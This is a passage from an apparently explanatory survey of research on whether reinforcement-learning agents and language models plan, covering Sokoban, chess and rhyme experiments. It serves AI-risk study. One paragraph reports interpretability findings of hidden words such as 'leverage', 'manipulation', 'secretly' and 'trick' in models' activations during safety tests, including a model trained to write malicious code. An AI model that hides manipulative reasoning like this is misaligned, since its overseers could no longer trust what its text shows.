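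Researchers can narrow down the system's objective by editing its predictions of other outcomes, such as danger or energy use, and seeing which edits change its choice. But they can only edit predictions that the system makes and that they know how to find.

### When nothing turns up

Sion's main experiment, with Google's Gemma-4-31B, had a negative result. The probe had to identify a state on the unchosen branch from six candidates, correctly in both of two matched graphs. Random guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a simple program that used a few features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

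This could mean that the model didn't represent the unchosen branch, but later checks showed that the method couldn't reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so it may also have missed a plan. Sion then ran an exploratory test with a different design, after confirming that the new method could detect what it was supposed to. It identified the right state 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, a difference well within what chance could produce. Sion doesn't conclude that the model lacks such representations, because the probe examined the activations just before the answer, and by then the model could have compared the branches and kept only the chosen one.

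Interventions can also produce false negatives. An ablation may have no effect because the network holds the same information somewhere else, as the cheese network apparently did. A steering attempt may fail because researchers chose the wrong direction. Earlier researchers had little success steering maze transformers along directions found with linear probes, and Spies and colleagues suggest a reason. One of their own models represented each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one shared with others, so pushing along a single direction would disturb both.

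Failing to find a plan is stronger evidence that a system doesn't plan if the system can do the task, the method detects similar information known to be present, and the researchers have searched all the layers and moments where a plan could be. Even then, it is evidence only against the kind of representation they looked for, on the tasks they used. The result is more convincing if they also find out how the system does the task instead. For example, if a coloured tile always marked the better corridor in the maze, and patching the tile's colour changed every turn while patching the route lengths changed none, we could be fairly confident that the network wasn't comparing routes in that maze. It might still compare them in a maze without the tile.

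## Do policies trained by reinforcement learning plan?

Some systems trained by reinforcement learning certainly plan, because their designers wrote a planning procedure and training only improved the numbers that procedure uses. It is less obvious whether a network can learn to plan when its designers give it neither a model of the world nor a way to search one. The best-studied case, a small network that plays the puzzle game *Sokoban*, seems to plan, though not quite as a textbook algorithm would.

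In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

### One decision by MuZero

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepMind's MuZero as an example of an agent that plans with an explicit world model. MuZero has three trained parts. The first turns what the system observes into a list of numbers representing the current situation. The second predicts the next list and any reward from such a list and a possible action. The third takes a list and gives a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward, called the *value*. DeepMind trained the parts together to predict rewards, values and actions, so the lists can leave out anything that doesn't affect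 these, such as the colour of a wall.

To choose an action, MuZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which follows one imagined line of play after another through the model. The value at the end of each line counts towards the average for the action that began it. In slightly simplified form, each new line begins with the action that has the highest score

$$Q(a) + P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)},$$

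where *Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far after action *a* (zero if the search hasn't tried it), *P*(*a*) is the probability that the network first gave the action, *n*(*a*) is the number of lines that began with it, and *N* is the total number of lines. The second term directs the search towards actions that looked promising at first but that it has rarely tried.

Suppose a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target blocks the corridor, so the player should push it aside. Values run from 0 (certain failure) to 1 (certain success). The network first assigns a probability of 0.6 to pushing the box onto the target and 0.4 to pushing it aside.

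| Imagined line | Score for "onto the target" | Score for "aside" | Line begins with | Value at its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Onto the target, which has the higher probability | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Onto the target, then one step further | 0, since the corridor is blocked |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.57 | Aside | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.15 | Aside, then one step further | 0.8 |

After searching a set number of lines, MuZero plays the action that began most of them, which here is pushing the box aside. The network's first probabilities favoured the wrong move, and the search corrected them by following the consequences one step further. This is clearly decision-time planning, because the system predicts outcomes with its second part and uses rewards and values to rate them.

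### A network with no model and no search

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without any of this machinery. Their network, called a DRC, plays Sokoban on a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, and each layer keeps a set of numbers in memory for every square of the grid. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and its memory carries over to the next move, so it can continue an earlier calculation. Training rewarded it for getting boxes onto targets and finishing levels, and penalized it slightly for every step.

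Guez and colleagues looked for three behaviours they would expect from a planner. One was coping with new situations. The network solved 99% of test levels it had not seen, while an earlier design with built-in machinery for simulating the future solved 84%. The network trained only on levels with four boxes but did nearly as well with seven. Another was learning from limited data. With only 10,000 training levels, the network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse.

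The last was making good use of extra time. Guez and colleagues made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept computing. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but did not improve the performance of a simpler network with memory.

The benefit from extra time fits planning better than stored responses, which would be ready at once. But it isn't conclusive, because a network might need several rounds of computation just to combine information from different parts of the grid. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Bush and colleagues examined this network's internals to find out whether it was planning or following complicated rules of thumb.

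### Reading a route from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This is close to Carlsmith's definition. They trained their own copy of the network until it solved 97.3% of unseen levels, then trained two kinds of probe on its memory. For each square, one kind predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever, and the other predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto it.

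Each probe gets only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, so it can't work out a route through the level by itself, as the maze probe in the last section might have. The probes did far better than similar ones given the level itself instead of the network's memory. Giving the probes the numbers for neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at that square.

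When Bush and colleagues drew their probes' predictions on the level, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on another copy of the network and tested them on harder levels. Their probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

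The network seems to represent where each box will go and work out the player's individual steps from that, rather than store its plan as a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict what the player would do at each of the next ten steps, and these did only modestly better than probes given just the level.

### How routes form and change

Bush and colleagues applied the probes after each round of computation and saw how the routes developed. Some routes grew forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets until they joined up, and several often grew at once. Sometimes a route went through a corridor where the player could not have got behind the box to push it, and the network then replaced that route with a longer one. Sometimes the network planned to push two boxes to the same target and then changed the plan for one of them.

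Bush and colleagues selected these examples, which therefore don't show how often the network corrects itself. A more systematic test used corridors like the one in the MuZero example. For each of four corridor lengths, the network attempted 80 levels with different amounts of extra time. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long (the shortest length), two extra steps when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the probes showed the player's route growing backwards from the far end. When the route reached the mouth of the corridor, the network changed its first move and pushed the near box out of the way. There is no obvious reason why a stored solution would take longer for a longer corridor.

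Bush and colleagues also changed the walls after a level had begun. When they blocked a route that the network was planning to use, it found another in all five of the examples they show. When they opened a better route by removing a wall, it switched to the new route in three of five examples and kept to the longer one in the other two. They suspect that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for improvements.

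This is a fairly good version of the barrier test, because walls did not appear or disappear during the training levels. An agent that relied on a successor representation would have kept predicting that the old route would work. The missed shortcuts are weaker evidence against planning than they may seem, since a person with a workable route may also fail to notice that a door has opened. But they suggest that the network doesn't always compare every available route.

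Another test used levels with no player. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, even with nobody to push the boxes, though in some of these levels the plan later vanished. Bush and colleagues say this supports the view that the network searches for ways to connect boxes with targets. It also suggests that the network's planning is narrow, because a planner that fully represented its own role would reject these routes as useless.

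### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally takes the shorter option. They edited its memory so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the start of the long route was marked with the direction that route takes. The player then took the long path in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. For box routes, the edits succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. In the examples they show, the rest of the network's plan changed to match the edit.

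Edits could also help the network. Without extra time, it failed all of another 200 corridor levels because it pushed the near box onto the target and blocked the way. Bush and colleagues edited its memory to represent a single future step, the player's move into the corridor. The network could then push the box aside first and solve levels it had failed. This is stronger evidence of planning than an edit that changes only the next move, because the represented future step shaped an earlier action that made that step possible.

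Taufeeque and colleagues tried single edits on difficult standard levels. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect 49% of the time, and many of the failed edits would have got the box stuck. At least one of the three alternative directions worked 83% of the time. If they stopped editing after imposing a poor plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it, which a fixed sequence of moves would not allow.

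### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. The network's plans were less accurate at the start of a circle than at similar times in other levels, and they improved about 60% faster during the circle. Making the player stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, the players stood still more and circled less.

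The circles therefore seem to give the network time to finish its plan before it makes a push that it can't undo. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) distinguishes thinking as computation inside a policy from thinking as an action that a policy selects. The Sokoban network does both, since it selects steps whose only use is to allow more computation. However, the circling may be a habit that training reinforced whenever the plan was incomplete, without the network predicting what the delay would achieve.

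### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out much of how the network does this (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). Its memory consists of 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square. They inspected all the channels by hand and found 59 that carry the plan. A high number in one of these means, for example, that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the share solved by 41.3%.

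The plan grows through the network's connections between neighbouring squares:

1. The network marks a few squares around each box and target as the beginnings of routes.
2. If a square is marked "right", the connections also mark the next square to the right, and so on. Other connections do the same backwards from the targets. Weaker ones let a route turn, so routes tend to go straight until something is in the way.
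3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, and a different route can then grow from there.
4. Where routes conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to get the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. They did this by making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. They also found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately.

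These connections encode how each push changes a box's position, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned model of what actions do. Bush and colleagues had already suggested that the network has an "implicit" world model, because it represents future actions and their relevant consequences, such as a target no longer being free once a box is on it. The network's knowledge of how boxes move is built into the connections that draw the routes, rather than held in a separate part that predicts the result of an action, as in MuZero.

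The two teams disagree somewhat about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues think its method strongly resembles a search that runs from both ends at once. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They could not find a representation of how good each plan was, and the extra time a level required did not match the effort a standard search algorithm needed.

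The mechanism they found later explains how both descriptions can be partly right. The network does compare alternatives, but these are pieces of a route. It drops a piece when that piece runs into an obstacle or has lower numbers than a competing piece, and nobody has shown that those numbers measure how good the outcome would be. So the network may not be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Carlsmith's standard is easier to meet. We can predict much of what the network will do with extra boxes, larger grids and new walls by assuming that it is trying to get boxes onto targets and knows how boxes move.

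### Looking ahead in a single pass

Chess is a harder case because the network studied has no memory in which a plan could develop from move to move. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines this network with a programmed search, but the network can also produce a move on its own after a single pass through its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs that the network looks ahead to future moves during that pass.

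Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that the network solves, that have only one best line of play, and that are hard to judge without thinking about later moves. They then used activation patching and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct first move. Suppose the solution is a knight check, a forced king move and then a rook move to an empty square. If the network only recognises a familiar pattern that calls for a knight check, its activations for that empty square shouldn't matter much more than those for other squares. They found that patching the squares where later moves in the solution land had unusually large effects. They also found that the network represents those later moves internally. To test the look-ahead further, they disabled *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one square to another.

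They conclude that look-ahead plays an important part in the network's choices in many tactically complex positions. They acknowledge that they don't know what algorithm produces it, and that they followed only one line of play, so they can't say whether the network compares lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) finds that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and reports evidence that it considers several sequences of moves. But this varies a great deal from one position to another.

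Look-ahead inside the network also doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 follow-up, repeats these tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", meaning that it ends up giving the correct move only a small probability. The paper argues that look-ahead still works as usual on these puzzles, but the network's learned preferences for certain kinds of move override it. This is an example of Carlsmith's distinction between being able to plan and behaving in a way that planning produces.

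### Grandmaster chess without a search program

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network to copy Stockfish's evaluations, and it reached grandmaster level on Lichess without a programmed search through later positions. Strong chess therefore doesn't require such a search, but it may still require planning. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside Leela's network, which also has no programmed search when used alone.

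This makes internal look-ahead in the Stockfish-trained network more plausible, but it is not direct evidence. That network learned to copy Stockfish's evaluations, whereas Leela's network learned from games that the engine played against itself. A network that copies evaluations might learn to look ahead, or it might learn a very large number of patterns that usually give the right evaluation.

The program evaluated the position afresh at each move, so solving a five-move chess puzzle doesn't show that its network foresaw all five moves at the start. Giving the network extra time, which was an informative test in Sokoban, wouldn't work here because the network makes a single pass and can't use the time. Researchers would need to patch its activations, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. If changing the activations on the squares of later moves disrupted the choice of first move, that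 would be evidence that the network looks ahead.

### AlphaStar

AlphaStar is probably the most interesting open case, because *StarCraft* is much more like the real world than chess or Sokoban. Players see only part of the map, they act in real time, and an early decision about what to build may matter many minutes later. DeepMind trained AlphaStar first to imitate human players and then by reinforcement learning in games against other versions of itself. It chooses its actions with a network that has a memory, without running a programmed search.

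AlphaStar's play over long periods is weak evidence that it plans. The human games it learned from contained successful long strategies, so it could have learned to carry them out without representing why they work. Reinforcement learning could then have adjusted those strategies to beat particular opponents. It could also have led the network to represent and compare future situations, as it apparently did in Sokoban. In 2021, Carlsmith left open whether AlphaStar plans. Better evidence would come from probes that predict its later attacks, and from edits that change the attack it intends and test whether what it builds beforehand changes to match.

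### From small worlds to broad ones

The Sokoban results show that training by reward alone can produce planning, so a policy may plan even if its designers gave it no model of its environment and no search algorithm. The results also fit the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that varied tasks favour policies that work out solutions as they go. The training set contained 900,000 different levels, and memorising their solutions would not have helped with new ones.

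It is much less clear how often this happens outside Sokoban, which suits this kind of network unusually well. The whole level is visible, every push has a predictable result, and what happens on a square depends only on the squares near it. The network's memory is laid out in the same grid as the game, so it can build a plan square by square, with the boxes and targets as obvious starting points. A company's finances have no such layout, so a system that planned about them would need a different way to represent the results of its actions.

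Bush and colleagues have some evidence that the result isn't limited to one network design. They trained a more ordinary network, with 24 processing blocks and no memory, in which plans seemed to develop from layer to layer. In two of the four levels they show, it had a workable plan by the tenth layer. They also report preliminary signs of planning in a simplified version of *Pac-Man*. But both games take place on small grids, and they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Guez and colleagues were similarly unsure whether their approach would work in environments of real-world complexity. Chess may also be a special case because, as Jenner and colleagues note, it might favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

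Even in Sokoban, the network's planning has a limited range. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final stage, which works only on 10-by-10 grids, so that it could attempt levels of other sizes. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. On simple zigzag paths, it solved every level up to 15 by 15 and none from 16 by 16 upwards, however much extra time it had. The later change to its connections extended this range, but researchers made that change rather than the network learning it. So a system can plan and still fail when the same kind of problem becomes longer, which makes it risky to predict its behaviour in a much larger world.

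### A verdict for each system

The table judges each system by Carlsmith's definition.

| System | World model | How it chooses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Learned, in a separate part | Programmed search through predicted outcomes | Planner |
| Sokoban network with memory | Built into the connections that extend routes | Grows, prunes and revises routes | Planner within Sokoban, though perhaps without comparing outcomes by value |
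| Sokoban network without memory | Probably similar | Routes develop from layer to layer | Probably a planner, on preliminary evidence |
| Leela's network on its own | Represents later moves, by an unknown method | Look-ahead combined with learned preferences | Plans in some positions |
| Stockfish-trained chess network | Unknown | Rates each legal move in a single pass | Undetermined |
| AlphaStar | Unknown | Network with memory, no programmed search | Undetermined |

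None of these systems has strategic awareness. The Sokoban network's model covers boxes, walls and targets, but not the computer it runs on or the people who could switch it off.

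## Do language models plan before they write?

Language models contain far more information about people, companies and computers than any game-playing network, so whether they use it to plan matters more to the risk argument. The hardest kind of planning to detect is *latent planning*, which happens in a model's internal states and never appears in its text. Researchers have mostly looked for it in very short texts, such as the second line of a rhyming couplet, where what the model would have to plan for is clear.

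### Why next-word training leaves the question open

A language model writes one token at a time. It reads the text so far, gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. In its basic training, the loss at position *i* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss does not depend on later tokens, which is a reason to doubt that training would produce a model that plans ahead.

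But the states a model computes at one position stay available at later ones, which read them through attention. Training minimises the sum of the losses over the whole text. If θ<sub>*i*</sub> stands for the weights as the model uses them at position *i*, the adjustment to them depends on

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell = \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The term with ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> rewards predicting the next token, and the sum rewards any computation at position *i* that improves later predictions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Looking ahead also helps because people often know where a sentence is going when they begin it, so a model that can guess the ending will predict the middle better.

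### Prepared early, or useful anyway?

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested two explanations for why a model's states contain information about later words. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something now only because it will help later. In *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps most with the next token also happens to help with later ones. To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained *myopic* models by removing the sum from the formula above. A myopic model can still use its earlier states, but training never rewards it for preparing those states for later use.

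The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model reads a list of random numbers. Usually it only has to repeat the current number, but with probability *p* it has to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten. A small network can't compute ten sines at once, so it does much better if it computes each one as the number arrives. The model learned to do this through ordinary training, even with *p* = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that a given sine will never be needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

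This shows that training can make a network prepare for the future, but the preparation doesn't have to involve foresight. The network computes the sine every time, in the same way that a young squirrel buries nuts without having lived through a winter.

Preparation helped only a little on ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained models with the same design as the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The average loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on (geometric) average. A model that couldn't use its earlier states at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the value of earlier states came from breadcrumbs. However, the texts were only 64 tokens long, which left little room for preparation to help.

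Pre-caching seemed to matter more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but these comparisons are less clean because Wu and colleagues started from models already trained in the ordinary way.

A model that does little pre-caching could still do latent planning. Suppose it has to choose between "a" and "an" and represents "accountant" as the word that will follow. That representation helps immediately, by favouring "an", and again one token later, when the model writes "accountant". It would therefore count as a breadcrumb rather than pre-caching, even though it lets a later word influence an earlier one.

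### A rabbit at the end of the line

The best-known evidence for latent planning comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". It also changed the words before the rhyme, since "like a starving" would make no sense before "habit". When they added a feature for "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the topic, the model wrote a line ending in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "green" or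 "rabbit" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

This is grade 3 evidence, because the represented word affects the steps that lead to it. It goes slightly beyond that grade because the model represented two possible endings at once. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model had improvised the others or their method had missed the plan. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model whose weights are not public, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

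### Choosing "an" for an accountant

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models. They tested whether the models met their two conditions: that a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, and that it also shapes the words before it. One of their test sentences was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next.

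All the models were good at choosing "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did this by always choosing "a". Larger models did better on "an", though of the models that Hanna and Ameisen examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose it correctly more than 80% of the time. Failing to work out the later word doesn't fully explain the smaller models' difficulty, because in a similar test they could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

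In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct, but had almost no effect on its use of "a", which it tends to write by default. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often had the same features, but fewer of them were active when the models made mistakes. Multiplying the features' activity by five corrected many of those mistakes.

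One could object that the model has learned "an accountant" as a fixed phrase. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose "is" over "are" because the number 1 is coming, and "is 1 dog left" is unlikely to be a fixed phrase. They also tested whether the "accountant" features favour "an" directly, perhaps because the model represents the two words similarly. The effect became much weaker when they froze all the other features, so the influence must pass partly through other features, such as those for writing an article.

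This meets both conditions, but the plan reaches only about a word beyond the one the model is choosing. Even at that range, the models did less well at choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and Hanna and Ameisen found no single planning mechanism that a model used for every task.

### Couplets in open models

A couplet requires the model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 first lines. The largest model they examined internally rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of the line, certain features indicated that a rhyme was due, and the model then looked back at the first line to find the right sound.

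To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features affected the ending. The words before the ending also changed, but that doesn't show that they led towards the new rhyme.

The researchers therefore removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under the intervention. They then had the model finish each line while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the earlier words of the altered line to fit the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to finish with it, but it was no easier than the original. The models thus met the condition about causing the later word but mostly failed the one about preparing for it. There were a few exceptions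 in the larger models. For example, a feature for "night" seemed to produce the whole phrase "in the night".

Ma and Rui asked where in the text a model stores the rhyme. They tested 14 models from three families, including Qwen-3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion. In each family's largest model, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe on the words that followed. They then replaced the model's internal state at the line break with one from a poem that needed a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, where 63% of the lines took the new rhyme. In the other models, the rhyme changed only when they replaced the state at the last word of the first line.

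The 95% interval for the 63% is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of poems, with 20 lines written for each. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A check with a different kind of intervention and much more data gave the same pattern across the three largest models, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of those five pairs.

Ma and Rui also traced how the rhyme information reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Around layer 30 of 62, five attention heads copy it from the last word of the first line. Replacing only what these heads had copied redirected the rhyme in 57% of the lines. The state at the line break therefore looks more like a record of the required sound than a plan for the line. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, not whether the words before it changed to fit, so Gemma-3-27B has been shown to pass only half of Hanna and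 Ameisen's test.

Maar and colleagues reached a much more confident conclusion from 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They call latent planning a "universal mechanism", present in models as small as 1 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they computed a steering vector from 85 first lines per sound and added it at one point near the end of a new first line. In one example, the first line ended in "wing". Without steering, the model continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards another sound, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

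Part of the disagreement is about where the researchers intervened. Much of Maar and colleagues' evidence comes from steering at the last word of the first line, which may just make the model treat "wing" as if it were "night". The model's rhyme would then change even if it had planned nothing and looked back for the rhyme only when it reached the end of its own line.

Their evidence that earlier words adapt to the coming rhyme is harder to explain away. They took second lines the models had written, removed the last word, and asked the model to finish each line without seeing the first. Although nothing now indicated that the line belonged to a poem, every model still chose the intended rhyme sound more often than chance. So the lines do lead towards their rhymes to some extent. Shared topics could produce some of this, since a first line about a bird's wing makes a second line about singing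 likely even if the model ignores rhyme. A better test is to compare second lines that follow the same first line under different steering, as in the "golden light" example, because the topic starts out the same.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the first line of the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model added "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" affected its output only at the last word, where clues about sound combined with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it". So Gemma improvised its rhyme, although Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have planned the one it wrote for the same line.

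| Model | Can researchers redirect the rhyme early? | Do the earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, at the line break | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui) | Yes, at the line break | Not tested |
| Qwen-3 14B (Hanna and Ameisen) | Fairly often, at the end of the first line | Rarely |
| 23 open models (Maar and colleagues) | Usually, near the end of the first line | More than chance |
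| Gemma-2-2B (Nainani and colleagues) | No, in one couplet | No, in one couplet |

### Planning in short programs

Code is a more practical place to look for planning, because an early choice can decide whether a program works. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve after *instruction tuning*, which is further training to follow requests. They counted the model as planning if a feature promoted a later token and if suppressing that feature changed the next token, changed something between the two tokens, and removed the later token from the program. By this standard, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. They gave the other 36 neither label.

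In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort pairs of items by their second element, which is element 1 in Python. When the model was writing a comma halfway through the instruction, a feature for "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model seems to have written the comma because it was going to specify which element to sort by.

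Another example is less convincing. The model wrote a formula containing "n+2", and Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for the "2" back to the first layer's state at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. Their prompts begin by telling the model to write a function, so at that point the model apparently hadn't yet read what the function should find. The feature there may be useful for many programs that contain a 2, but it can't be a plan for this formula. The researchers also report features that met both criteria even though most of the tokens those features promoted were unrelated to the task. The count of 13 is therefore probably too high.

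They also compared the tuned model with the original, which was trained only to predict text. The original solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In the task with the formula, it seemed to be preparing for two different continuations, one of them wrong. When the researchers suppressed the wrong one, the model wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The evidence is only suggestive because they tested so few tasks.

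### Paragraphs and outlines

To plan a whole essay, a model would need to represent much more than its next rhyme. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the next paragraph from a small Llama model's state at the break before it. One method copied this state into a fresh run of the model with no other text and let the model write. Another trained a simple decoder to turn the state into a summary of the coming paragraph, which a second program converted into words.

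They measured how similar in meaning the recovered text was to what the model actually wrote next, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. The fresh run scored 0.43 and the decoder 0.55, compared with 0.20 for text written with no information and 0.50 for text written from the first five tokens of the real paragraph. So the state at the break was about as informative as those five tokens.

Most of this information was about the subject. The decoder got the general subject area right 76% of the time, but it matched the paragraph's details moderately well in only 3% of cases, compared with 15% for the fresh run. Recovering an outline of the whole answer from the model's state just after the user's question worked even less well. In a larger model, information about the next paragraph's topic was weak until the paragraph break, which suggests that the model wasn't preparing that paragraph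 while it wrote the one before.

Pochinkov and colleagues treat any such recoverable information as planning, but Hanna and Ameisen's standard requires more. A user's question usually determines what an answer will be about, so a state that summarises the question will also reveal the topic of the next paragraph. The fresh run shows that the copied state can influence what a model writes, but not that the state contains a sequence of steps or that earlier sentences prepare for later ones.

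### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes a way to examine a model's activations without choosing a word to search for in advance. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the activations that most raises the chance, averaged over a thousand texts, that the model will output the word now or later. Researchers can then list, at any moment, the words that the model is most ready to output.

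Many of these words never appear in the output. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the list included "halfway" and "done" while the model was counting. In safety tests, the list included words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's text showed no such thoughts. A model that researchers had trained to write malicious code had "secretly" and "trick" on its list.

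When these representations were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic says in its summary of the work that the representations play no part in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech, simple recall and grammar.

This is good evidence of reasoning that doesn't appear in the text, and a planner needs to keep track of progress. Evidence of planning would also have to show, for example, that the model represents an outcome it could bring about and chooses its words to achieve it. The word "leverage" might come from a model working out how to use leverage, or from one that has only recognised that the story it is reading is about blackmail.

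### Boards, maps and world models

A planner also needs a world model, and training on text alone can produce something like one. The usual example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Ma and Rui cite studies that found representations of the board inside such transformers and showed that researchers could change the output by editing those representations. The maze transformers that Spies and colleagues studied are similar.

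But a model can predict well without a coherent picture of what it is predicting. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through New York. The models learned to give plausible directions, but the street map implied by their answers was incoherent. A planner using such a map might do well on familiar trips and then send a driver down a street that doesn't exist. Both results come from small models trained on one kind of sequence. They show that learning to predict sequences well can produce a usable world model but doesn't guarantee one.

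A language model needs only a very simple world model to write a couplet. Its actions change only the text, so the world model just has to represent how one word makes others more or less suitable.

### Is planning a word planning in pursuit of an objective?

A system could meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions without having any objectives. Suppose a model expects the next noun to be "accountant" with probability 0.7, "auditor" with probability 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with probability 0.2. An accurate predictor should then give "an" a probability of 0.8. If researchers remove "accountant" from the model's expectations and the other two nouns keep their proportions, the probability of "an" falls to 0.33. The representation of "accountant" causes both the later word and the article that suits it. But the model needn't prefer to write about accountants, since it may only be estimating what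 a person would write.

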